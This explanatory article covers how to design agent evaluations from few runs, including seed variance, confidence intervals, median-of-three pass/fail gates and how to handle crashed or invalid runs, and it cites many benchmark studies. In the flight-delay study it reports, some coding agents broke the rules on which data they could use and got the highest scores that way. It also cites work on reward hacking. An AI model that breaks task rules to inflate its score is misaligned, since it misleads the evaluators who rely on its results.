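# Designing agent evaluations with few runs: pilots, seed counts, confidence intervals and pass/fail gates

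## Why the same agent scores differently each time

Agent evaluation measures how well an AI agent performs on tasks that have a fixed scoring method. An agent here is a language model together with a scaffold, the program that carries out the model's commands (in a shell, a browser or some other tool) and returns the output to the model. A task might be to fix a bug in a software project, with automated tests to check the fix. A run is one complete attempt at a task, or one complete pass through a whole task set. The most common score is the pass rate, the share of tasks the agent solves in one pass through the set. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers compute this score from a single run per task.

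When the same agent runs the same tasks again, it usually gets a different score. This problem predates agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recounts that deep reinforcement learning researchers were already struggling to tell improvements from chance in 2018.

Suppose a team must decide whether to release a new agent and has agreed to ship any agent that scores above 63%. That threshold is the bar, and the rule that turns the score into a decision is the gate. The team runs the agent through 500 tasks three times, each time under a new seed, which is the label of one independent repetition. The pass rates are 62.4%, 63.2% and 65.2%, so the team takes the middle value, 63.2%, and ships the agent. The agent was the same in all three runs, but the first run alone would have failed the gate, while either of the others would have passed it. Three runs are a typical pilot, a small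 study that prepares for a full study, in which the team fixes the size and analysis in advance so that the result can support the decision. Here the team used the pilot in place of the full study.

### Six terms on three scores

The three scores have a mean of 63.6% and a median, or middle score, of 63.2%. The median would still be 63.2% if the best run had reached 75%. The standard deviation, which describes how far single runs typically lie from the mean, is 1.4 points. It is called the run-to-run standard deviation because it comes from repeated runs of one unchanged agent.

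The standard error is the standard deviation that the mean would show if the team repeated the whole three-run study many times. It is estimated by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 1.44/√3, or 0.8 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value, meaning the average pass rate over an endless series of runs on these same 500 tasks. For the three scores, the interval runs from 60.0% to 67.2%. It is this wide because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the usual formula multiplies the standard error by 4.3, compared with about 2 for a large study. How the agent would do on other tasks is a further uncertainty, which repeated runs on the same tasks do not reduce.

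The power of a study design is the probability that the study detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. The customary target is 80%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents with that power takes about nine runs of each.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. With a temperature above 0, two runs can differ from the first word.

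An agent's output often varies between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's probabilities are calculated from many such sums, so they can differ slightly between runs. These differences change which token is picked only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this in two answers to the same question. In one, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

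Explanations differ for why the order of the additions changes. Yuan and colleagues point to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, finds that account incomplete, because a matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on one processor with the same data gave exactly the same result every time. The result did change with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. One row of numbers gave different values when multiplied alone and as part of a batch of 2,048. Batch size varies with traffic, so the answer to one user's request depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This explanation is more useful to anyone evaluating a hosted model, because it identifies a cause that the evaluator can neither see nor control.

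Yuan and colleagues measured the size of the effect by running models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With numbers in a common 16-bit format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. In a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. The 16-bit figure is high in large part because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

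### How one token changes the solution

Everything an agent writes becomes part of the input for what it writes afterwards. Once two runs differ by a single token, the probabilities of all later tokens also differ, which leads to different commands and then different tool output.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two runs of the same agent diverged on a task from Django, a Python web framework. The task was to add a method that lets programmers loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object. At temperature 0, the two runs produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched one file, whose location it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. The first put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's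 syntax, and failed. The second examined more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

A single pair of runs cannot prove that those few words decided the outcome, because either opening might lead to success in another run. But such an early split is typical. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained specially for coding, runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the usual temperature. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed the split to a median of token 56 but did not prevent it.

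Such a split is also easy to miss in a log. Both Django runs began by calling the same search program in the same shell and differed only in where they searched, so a record of tool names alone would not show the difference. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of 19 tool-calling tasks, describes a general pattern in which two runs call the same tools in the same order but with different arguments.

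### Tools, machines and hosted services

The environment also adds variation, because a command may time out on a busy machine and finish on an idle one. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and processor limits. Under the strictest setting, the system killed the agent's environment as soon as it exceeded its allotment, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. Without a cap, errors affected 0.5% of tasks and the pass rate was 6 percentage points higher.

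Only part of that gap is chance. Up to three times the specified resources, the extra headroom mostly absorbed brief spikes in use, and the pass rate stayed within noise. Beyond that level, the agent could install large packages and run heavy test suites that it couldn't before, which in effect made the test easier. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because the hosted model responded more slowly at busy hours, but it did not measure this. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors as a result.

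Hosted models also change over time, which is a different problem from scatter. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies, ignored one setting for the amount of reasoning on recent Claude models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the setting on. A team that sent the same request in May and in July may therefore have tested two different agents. According to OpenRouter's notice of the change, Claude Opus 4.7 also no longer accepts a temperature, so the greedy setting is not available for that model. Tasks can change too. Snorkel AI reports that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were repaired, some because outside software had changed since the benchmark was created. AWS promises on its *Claude Opus 4.7* page to keep the model available only until 16 April 2027, so an evaluator who relies on AWS may be unable to repeat a study after that date.

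Three runs on one afternoon will not reveal changes in the service over time, even if their scores agree closely. A team comparing two agents should alternate their runs over the same days, so that any change in the service affects both. If it compares today's runs with a score from last spring, it can't separate the difference between the agents from the effect of changes to the service since then.

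### How large the spread is

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect of these causes when the set-up stays fixed. They used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve an issue from a real software project. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures and ran each of the 12 settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each setting, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

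| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature: mean (standard deviation) | Temperature 0: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
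| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any row, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other. A team that chooses temperature 0 to make scores repeatable may get no extra repeatability and a worse agent than the one it means to ship. The smaller differences in the table deserve less weight because each standard deviation is estimated from only ten runs. An observed value of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.7.

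A little arithmetic explains why the spread has this size. If the agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and chance acts separately on each task, the run-to-run standard deviation of the pass rate over *N* tasks is

√( Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) ) / *N*.

A task that the agent always solves or always fails adds nothing to the variance between runs, and a task that it solves half the time adds the most. For a given average pass rate, the variance is largest when the agent has the same probability of solving every task. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, which averaged 63.5%, that maximum corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The observed standard deviation was half that, so the agent nearly always solved or nearly always failed many of the 500 tasks. The maximum also falls as agents improve. If tasks vary independently, an agent that solves 90% of 500 tasks cannot have a standard deviation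 above 1.3 points. None of these agents solved more than about 64%, so their figures may overstate the spread of a stronger agent.

*ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect conditions such as expiry times and request rate limits, using a simulated clock to remove real delays. Over three runs per model at temperature 0, eight tasks accounted for most of the run-to-run variation, and the other 25 were essentially deterministic. The unstable tasks were mainly those in which the result depended on the agent's timing decisions.

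Other studies report both smaller and larger spreads than the Stockholm figures. *MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system for agents on 1,540 questions, reports six repeats at temperature 0 that differed by at most 13 questions, or 0.84 points. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports standard deviations on a database benchmark from 1.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.2 for GPT-4o, each based on only three repeats. If the spread is below half a point and the agent beats the pass threshold by five points, one run is enough to show that it passes on those tasks. But a team has to measure the spread with its own model and benchmark rather than rely on figures from others.

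### What a seed redraws

People re-randomize different things when they change the "seed". The unit of replication is whatever a study repeats independently, and the number of those repetitions determines how much evidence the study provides. False replication is the mistake of counting anything else as a repetition.

When a language model judges the agent, some of the variation in scores can come from the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, measured this variation for its own judge. Across three runs of the whole evaluation, pass rates had standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Rerunning only the judge three times on fixed transcripts gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79. Three repetitions are too few for precise estimates, but the judge evidently adds appreciable variation. Judging the same transcript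 three times still counts as one run of the agent, because it doesn't show what the agent would do on another attempt.

The same reasoning applies to systems that are themselves produced by a random process. Training a model involves chance, and so does an automated search that rewrites an agent's prompts and code over many generations and keeps the best version. Repeating the training or search with the same recipe yields a different agent. If a team trains one agent by a new method and scores it on 500 tasks, it has 500 observations of that agent but only one of the method. Running all the tasks ten times increases the observations of the agent to 5,000 but adds none of the method.

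*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), an audit of compressed models, shows how much this can matter. The models answered test questions and were not agents, but the design cleanly separates the two levels. GPTQ and AWQ compress a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, and both use a sample of ordinary text, called the calibration sample, as a guide. Singh drew five calibration samples, one per seed, and gave each to both methods, so every seed produced a new pair of compressed models. Singh did this for four models and tested the compressed versions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

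He then compared the spread across seeds with the item-level standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions and is what most published error bars show. On MMLU, the seed-level standard deviation of whichever method varied more was 1.6 to 5.9 times as large as the item-level standard error. Someone who compressed a model once with that method and reported the usual error bar would have understated the uncertainty about the method by a factor of roughly two to six. On GSM8K, the two quantities were similar in size, so other studies cannot assume the MMLU ratio.

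In five of the eight comparisons, whether GPTQ or AWQ scored higher depended on the seed used to pick the calibration samples. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the two methods' averages differed by 1.7 points, while GPTQ's scores spanned 4.0 points across seeds. Averages over all five seeds varied much less than single-seed scores, but Singh cautions that his results don't show that five seeds are enough in general.

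When a team has *S* separately trained agents and runs each *R* times on a fixed task set, the standard error of the average score is

√( σ²ₜ/*S* + σ²ᵣ/(*S* × *R*) ),

where σₜ is the standard deviation between trainings and σᵣ the run-to-run standard deviation of one trained agent. Take 2 points for the first and 1.5 for the second, purely as an illustration. One trained agent with ten runs gives a standard error of 2.1 points, and a hundred runs of it would still give 2.0. Five trained agents with two runs each also make ten runs, and the standard error is 1.0.

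The choice between the two designs depends on the decision the team has to make. The team in the opening example intends to ship the agent it tested, so it needs to repeat only the runs of that agent, and randomness in training doesn't matter. If the same team wants to adopt the training method for all its future agents, it has to train again, because its three seeds tested only one agent produced by that method.

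## What the median of three runs can and cannot show

The team in the opening example shipped its agent because the median of three runs, 63.2%, was above the bar of 63%. Elementary probability is enough to calculate how often this procedure gives the wrong answer if the runs are independent and the set-up stays the same, so that every score comes from the same distribution.

### How closely three runs locate the true score

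The true median is the score that half of an endless series of runs would exceed. Each run has an even chance of landing above or below it, as in a coin toss. The range from the lowest to the highest of three scores misses the true median only when all three runs land above it, which has probability (1/2)³, or when all three land below it, which has the same probability. The range therefore contains the true median with probability

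1 − 2(1/2)³ = 75%.

The range of three runs contains the true median 75% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution, and tied scores can only raise that figure. In the opening example, the range is 62.4% to 65.2%. A bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs, doesn't help, because no mean or median of resampled runs can lie outside the range. With five runs, the range contains the true median 94% of the time, and with six, 97%.

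The same arithmetic limits what a significance test can detect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a pilot that compared trained models in pairs over three seeds. The differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, all positive. If there were no true difference, each was equally likely to be positive or negative, so the eight possible combinations of signs were equally likely. One has three positive signs, and two have three matching signs. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme when no true difference exists, is 0.125 for a test in one direction and 0.25 for a test in both. Larger differences would not have lowered either value. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean difference ran from −0.023 to 0.069, which includes zero, so the pilot did not settle whether there was a difference even though all three seeds agreed.

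If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the true median equals the true mean, and the two statistics can compete on precision. With a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the median of three is

σ√(1 − √3/π) = 0.67σ,

while that of the mean of three is σ/√3, or 0.58σ. Take σ as 1.5 points, the middle value that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. The median of three then has a standard deviation of 1.0 points and the mean 0.87. The median is less precise because the highest and lowest scores serve only to show which score is in the middle, and how far away they lie makes no difference. A mean of 2.2 runs would be as precise as a median of three, so a team that reports the median loses the equivalent of about three quarters of a run.

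### How often the gate is wrong

Let *p* be the probability that a single run clears the bar. The median of three clears it when at least two of the runs do. All three clear it with probability *p*³, and exactly two do with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding these gives the probability that the agent passes:

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

The gate is therefore a majority vote among three pass/fail results. If a single run clears the bar 10% of the time, the median clears it 2.8% of the time. The median's rate is 16% when the single-run rate is 25%, 35% when it is 40%, and 50% when it is 50%. The vote helps a good deal when single runs are rarely wrong, but very little when they often are.

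Now suppose the bar is 30%, the agent's true score is 29% and the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points. This agent should fail. It passes on a single run if that run scores at least one point too high, which is 0.67 standard deviations and happens 25% of the time. By the formula, it passes on the median of three runs 16% of the time. The mean of three runs has a standard deviation of 0.87 points, so it has to be at least 1.15 standard deviations too high, which happens 12% of the time. The mean of nine runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the agent passes 2% of the time.

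The table gives the probability of passing for other true scores, with the same bar and spread.

| True score | One run | Median of three | Mean of three | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (at the bar) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 29.5% | 37% | 31% | 28% | 16% |
| 29% | 25% | 16% | 12% | 2% |
| 28.5% | 16% | 7% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 28% | 9% | 2% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 27% | 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

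The errors are symmetrical, so an agent with a true score of 31% fails a median-of-three gate 16% of the time.

Having only three runs causes more error here than using the median. Switching to the mean of three runs lowers the error rate from 16% to 12%, while keeping the median and running the agent nine times lowers it to 5%.

An agent whose true score is exactly at the bar passes half the time, no matter how many runs the team does. As the true score gets closer to the bar, the number of runs needed for a reliable result grows quickly. If the true score is 29.5%, a team would need the mean of 36 runs to bring the error rate down to 2%. Before paying for those runs, the team should ask whether half a point matters to the decision.

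These error rates depend on the spread between runs, which can be much larger than 1.5 points. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 32 scientific programs to speed up and scored the share of running time that each agent saved. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the overall score was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. At those spreads, an agent one point below the bar would pass a median-of-three gate 27% and 37% of the time, respectively. Both standard deviations are rough because each comes from only three runs.

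### When three runs are enough

The median of three works well when the true score is two standard deviations from the bar. As the last row of the table shows, the gate then gives the wrong result about once in 650 times. A team gains little from more runs on the same tasks if it already knows its run-to-run spread and its scores all lie far from the bar.

Three runs can also expose a false lead. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run, with an advantage of 0.300 on one task. She then ran each configuration three times on the same five tasks. The lead shrank to 0.0035, and the advantage on that one task, which had come from a single unusually low score, disappeared.

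A small pilot can also reveal a large difference. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents with and without memory to find and pick up a ball in a small simulated maze. In a pilot with three seeds, the agent with memory led every time, by 17 to 42 percentage points. It led by 25 points in the 30-seed study, so the direction in the pilot was correct, although three seeds can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

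Running more seeds could not have shown why the agent with memory led, however. Reveron-Fonseca gave an agent without memory the current time step number, and at equal size it came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from keeping track of time.

The same study shows how much information a team can lose by keeping only a yes/no verdict for each run. Reveron-Fonseca's protocol counted the task as "acquired" once an agent's success rate reached a set level at two consecutive checks during training. When he tested the saved agents again without retraining them, many verdicts changed. Luck in the test episodes accounted for 76% of the variation in the verdict between seeds. About ten pairs of seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success rates, but about a hundred would have been needed using the verdict. A team that records "two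 of three runs passed" should therefore keep the three scores as well.

### What the median hides

The comparison between median and mean has so far assumed that scores are normally distributed. This is often reasonable for a pass rate over hundreds of tasks, because the sum of many separate successes and failures tends towards a normal distribution. It is much less safe for repeated attempts at one task, for separately trained agents, or when faults can spoil a whole run.

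Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 independent runs per task for each of two algorithms. Only about 32% of the distributions showed no significant departure from normal. Many of the others had a long tail on one side or two peaks. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, failed. By the majority-vote formula, the median of three such runs would be a failed run 22% of the time. In the other 78% of three-run studies, a reader who saw only the median would not see that 30% of runs fail.

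Rarer failures are harder still to see. If 10% of runs fail, the median of three is free of failure with probability

1 − (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 97%.

When an agent fails in 10% of runs, the median of three runs misses the failures mainly because there are so few runs. All three succeed 73% of the time (0.9³), and then the mean shows no failure either. In another 24% of studies, exactly one run fails, which lowers the mean but leaves the median at the level of a successful run. A team needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once, and three clean runs set only a very weak upper limit on the failure rate.

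*Persuasion Index* (2026) reports a real failure of this kind. The study trained a text classifier ten times on each dataset, changing only the seed. One run collapsed and scored zero on F1, a measure of how well the classifier finds the cases it is looking for. A random choice of three of those ten runs leaves out the collapsed run 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, it is the lowest of the three, so it cannot be the median.

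When scores have two peaks, the median of three runs falls in one peak or the other, and chance can decide which. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied errors in the store of notes that an agent writes for itself. In an early experiment with three seeds and 15 runs, the store ended up clean in eight runs and captured by an error in seven, so the median run was clean. A repeat with 44 new seeds and 220 runs produced 39 clean stores, 173 captured ones and eight in between. The median run was captured, and the share of clean runs fell from 53% to 18%. Runs with the same seed tended to end alike, so the study estimated that the first 15 runs were equivalent to about four independent observations.

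Repeating the same training with different seeds can produce success rates across almost the whole scale. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports on agents that learn to operate software by clicking. An earlier draft relied on one trained agent, which succeeded in none of 14 attempts. When the researchers repeated the training with five seeds, success rates ranged from 0.00 to 0.86. To test whether averaging helps, they also split the seeds for each setting into two halves. The mean of several seeds in one half predicted the other half's mean 1.3 to 1.7 times as accurately as a single run did.

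### The case for the median

The best reason to use a median is that one bad measurement can't move it far. Suppose the first run in the opening example had crashed and the software had recorded a score of zero. The three scores would be 0%, 63.2% and 65.2%. Their mean would be 42.8%, which describes neither the crash nor the agent's usual performance, but their median would still be 63.2%. If a server failure caused the crash, the median is the sensible result to report, even if nobody investigates.

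But if the agent caused the crash, perhaps by using up all the memory, its users will meet the same problem, and a median of 63.2% is too favourable. The team has to find out why a run crashed before scoring it. Liu and colleagues set out a rule for this in version 1.1 of their benchmark. When the infrastructure or the connection to the model fails and leaves no valid result, a new run replaces the old one. This replacement is fixed in advance so that nobody can rerun a task until the result looks better. When the agent produces wrong output, exceeds the memory limit or runs out of time, the run counts and scores zero.

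Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. The provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs in that benchmark. Liu and colleagues counted these as failures, for a score of 59.4%, and also published the agent's score on the other 29 tasks, 65.6%. A median of repeated runs could not have settled which score to use, because that depends on what the reader wants to know. A user whose own work might trigger the same safety system should look at the lower score, while one who wants to know how well the agent optimizes code without interruption may prefer the higher one.

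Other studies treat runs without a score differently. Many entries on the leaderboard of *MLE-Bench*, which tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions, have failing scores filled in for incomplete seeds. *Identical Runs, Different Results* also counts a run as a failed attempt when its delivered code cannot produce a score. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) instead leaves out runs that do not complete, for example because the budget ran out, and separately records whether each completed run was a genuine attempt. This makes it easier to see how good the genuine attempts are, but an agent that often exhausts its budget will look better than it is in practice unless the completion rate is reported with the score.

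Outliers can also be too high. *Identical Runs, Different Results* had agents improve a model that predicts flight delays. In a few runs, the agents broke the rules on which data they could use, and these runs included the highest scores. With every run included, the agent Hermes had a higher mean than OpenCode on one language model, 0.7427 to 0.7417. Without the rule-breaking runs, OpenCode had the higher mean, 0.7400 to 0.7379. A median would have reduced their effect, but the right fix is to detect and exclude such runs, because they aren't valid attempts at the task. The medians of the valid runs put Hermes ahead again, 0.7404 to 0.7402. Even with about 50 valid runs per agent, these differences are too small to show which agent is better.

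A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With three runs, discarding the highest and lowest scores leaves the median. With more runs, a trimmed mean is usually more precise than a median for normally distributed scores, and it still resists outliers. However, it also removes genuine failures. If 18 of 20 runs score 64% and two score zero, the mean is 57.6%, but discarding the top and bottom quarters before averaging gives 64%.

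Most decisions about an agent depend on its expected performance, which is a mean. Suppose one agent solves 60 of its 100 daily support tickets, while another solves 64 on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth. Over 100 days the first solves 6,000 tickets and the second about 5,760, yet the second has the higher median. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend always reporting the average pass rate of a single attempt to measure expected performance. To measure consistency, they add the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds and the probability that all *k* succeed. A team worried about unreliable agents learns more from the latter than from a median.

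The median is still useful when the typical value matters and extreme values are common, as with the time an agent takes. Some fields also use it by convention, but with more runs. *Agentic Optimization* (2026), which tests agents on engineering design problems, compares them by the medians of ten runs. *GoAnt* (2026), a study of agents that search for trading signals, reports both the median and the mean of five seeds, because a gap between them can reveal that a result depends on one lucky seed. In the opening example, a best run of 75% would have raised the mean to 66.9%, far enough above the median to make someone look at that run. With only three runs, however, printing all three scores is simpler. Jarmak recommends publishing every run's score with the mean and standard deviation.

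### Medians within a task and across tasks

Another way to use a median in a benchmark score, with different consequences, is to run each task three times, keep the middle result, and average these results over the tasks. Version 1.0 of Accelerate Bench reported the run with the median reward out of three, while version 1.1 scores one run per task.

For pass/fail tasks, the median of three runs is a majority vote on each task, which changes what the score measures. A task that the agent solves 70% of the time counts as solved 78% of the time, and one that it solves 30% of the time counts as solved 22% of the time. An agent with a 70% chance of solving each task has the same expected pass rate as an agent that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. After the majority vote, the first scores about 78% and the second still scores 70%. This distortion grows with the number of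 runs per task, and with very many runs the first agent's score would approach 100%.

To compute a median over tasks, the evaluator averages the runs of each task and then takes the middle value of those averages. Reinforcement learning researchers long used this median for video games because an agent's scores on a few games can be large enough to dominate a mean.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that with few runs this median varied greatly and was biased, meaning that its average over many repeated studies differed from the true value. They found that it needed 50 to 100 runs on Atari 100k, a set of video games in which agents get limited practice. Most published results on that benchmark came from three or five runs. The median over tasks also depends only on the tasks in the middle, so an agent could drop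 to zero on its worst tasks, up to nearly half of the total, without changing the median.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean instead. This is a trimmed mean that discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores from all runs and tasks and averages the middle half. It uses more of the data than a median does, and a few enormous game scores cannot dominate it. Their advice was for scores on a continuous scale and does not carry over to pass/fail results. An agent that solves 60% of its attempts has an interquartile mean of 70%, and any agent that solves at least 75% has one of 100%. The median over tasks is even cruder, because it is 100% for any agent that solves more than half of them. The ordinary mean is the better choice for pass/fail results because they contain no enormous values to guard against.

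### Where the two habits came from

The rule of three seeds for agents comes in large part from *MLE-Bench*, whose instructions recommend repeating each evaluation with at least three seeds because agents "can be quite high-variance". Machine time is an obvious reason not to ask for more. At 24 hours per competition, one pass through all 75 competitions takes 1,800 hours, and three passes take 5,400.

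The instructions specify the mean plus or minus one standard error and don't mention a median. For normal scores, that range contains the true mean only 58% of the time with three runs, compared with 68% with many runs. Small samples can also produce an error bar of zero. Disarray, an agent on the leaderboard, scored 90.91% ± 0.00 on the 22 easiest competitions, which means that it won medals in 20 of them in every run. Three identical counts don't prove that an agent is perfectly consistent, because three runs would still agree about 8% of the time if its medal count had a standard deviation of one.

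Using only a few runs was common earlier in reinforcement learning, where every run means training a new agent. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that three to ten runs were usual in the field. Jarmak recounts an early warning from 2017, when Henderson and colleagues ran the same algorithm on two groups of five seeds and got results that looked as though they came from different algorithms. There may be an older precedent in statistics. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) refers to a three-seed protocol in the style of Leo Breiman's 1996 work. When the study compared seeds 1, 25 and 50 with the average of 100 seeds, the better method often differed among the three. Even when it was the same for all three, the average of 100 could favor the other method.

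The median has a clearer origin in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model for a particular task. *RoBERTa* (2019), which introduced a widely used language model, reported the median of five random initializations for each task on its development data. Fine-tuning runs can differ greatly and sometimes collapse, as the classifier in *Persuasion Index* did, so a statistic that resists outliers is attractive. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier model, BERT, many times while changing only the seed. They beat previously published results for the same model by 7 points on two of the tasks by keeping the best runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) still found significant variation between seeds on many standard language tasks.

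Agent evaluations still commonly use three runs, though they often report the results more cautiously. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, gives the mean of three runs and describes its standard deviations as rough estimates, without deriving confidence intervals from them. One of the three runs was chosen because it was the complete run closest to the result in the main table, which probably makes the spread look smaller than it is.

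*MLE-Bench* set three seeds as a minimum for reporting a mean, and *RoBERTa* used the median to summarize five separately trained models. A gate based on the median of three runs combines the run count from the first with the statistic from the second, but neither paper proposed comparing that median with a fixed threshold to decide what ships.

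## A comparison that went from three runs to fifty-two

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia and Szilard Pafka measured how often three-run comparisons give the wrong answer, using 584 runs of coding agents on a single machine-learning task. They first compared agents with three runs each, then repeated part of the comparison with 52, far more than teams normally use.

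### The task and its score

Each run starts with a working program that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and predicts from eight facts about the flight, such as the carrier and the route. The agent edits the program to try to improve its predictions. It can train the model on 100,000 flights from 2005 and test it up to 40 times on another 100,000 from 2006, called the evaluation set. When the agent finishes, the researchers score its final program on a holdout set of a million other flights from 2006, which no agent sees.

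The score is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen late flight than to a randomly chosen on-time one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The starting program has an AUC of 0.7148, so it assigns the late flight a higher risk in about 71 of 100 such pairs.

The score contains very little noise. The holdout is so large that the choice of flights adds a standard error of only about 0.0005. Retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002 at most in the cases the researchers checked. The differences between runs therefore come almost entirely from the programs the agents wrote.

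Scaffolds such as Hermes and OpenCode work with many language models. The study calls each combination of a scaffold and a model a pairing.

### Three runs per pairing

The first study ran each pairing of six scaffolds and six hosted models three times. For each model, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka divided the gap between the best and worst scaffold averages by the typical gap between the best and worst runs of a single pairing. The ratios were 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.9 and 3.0.

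Chance alone would produce a ratio of about 0.9, so a ratio of 1 is little evidence that the scaffolds differ. If all six scaffolds were equally good and the run-to-run standard deviation were σ, each three-run average would have a standard deviation of σ/√3. The highest and lowest of six normally distributed values lie about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so the six averages would span about 1.46σ. Three runs of one pairing typically span about 1.6σ, and 1.46 divided by 1.6 is about 0.9.

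The ratios of 1.9 and 3.0 each came from a single scaffold that used little of its computing budget. In the later, larger study, runs that used more computing tended to score higher, so these gaps may well be real, but they don't help rank the other five scaffolds. The researchers estimate that three runs per scaffold are enough to distinguish two scaffolds chosen in advance if they differ by about 0.02.

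Three runs were enough to reveal some large practical differences. All three runs of one model in the Codex scaffold failed to start because the service rejected the format of Codex's requests. At list prices, a run with another model cost $0.05 to $0.11 in the pi scaffold and $1.21 to $2.95 in Claude Code. Most of that gap arose because the service rarely gave Claude Code the discount for input the model had already processed.

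### Fifty-two runs per pairing

For the second study, the researchers kept three scaffolds and two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules, and the table covers the other 302.

| Scaffold and model | Valid runs | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.7359 | 0.0104 |
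| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.7404 | 0.0112 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.7402 | 0.0097 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.7418 | 0.0096 |
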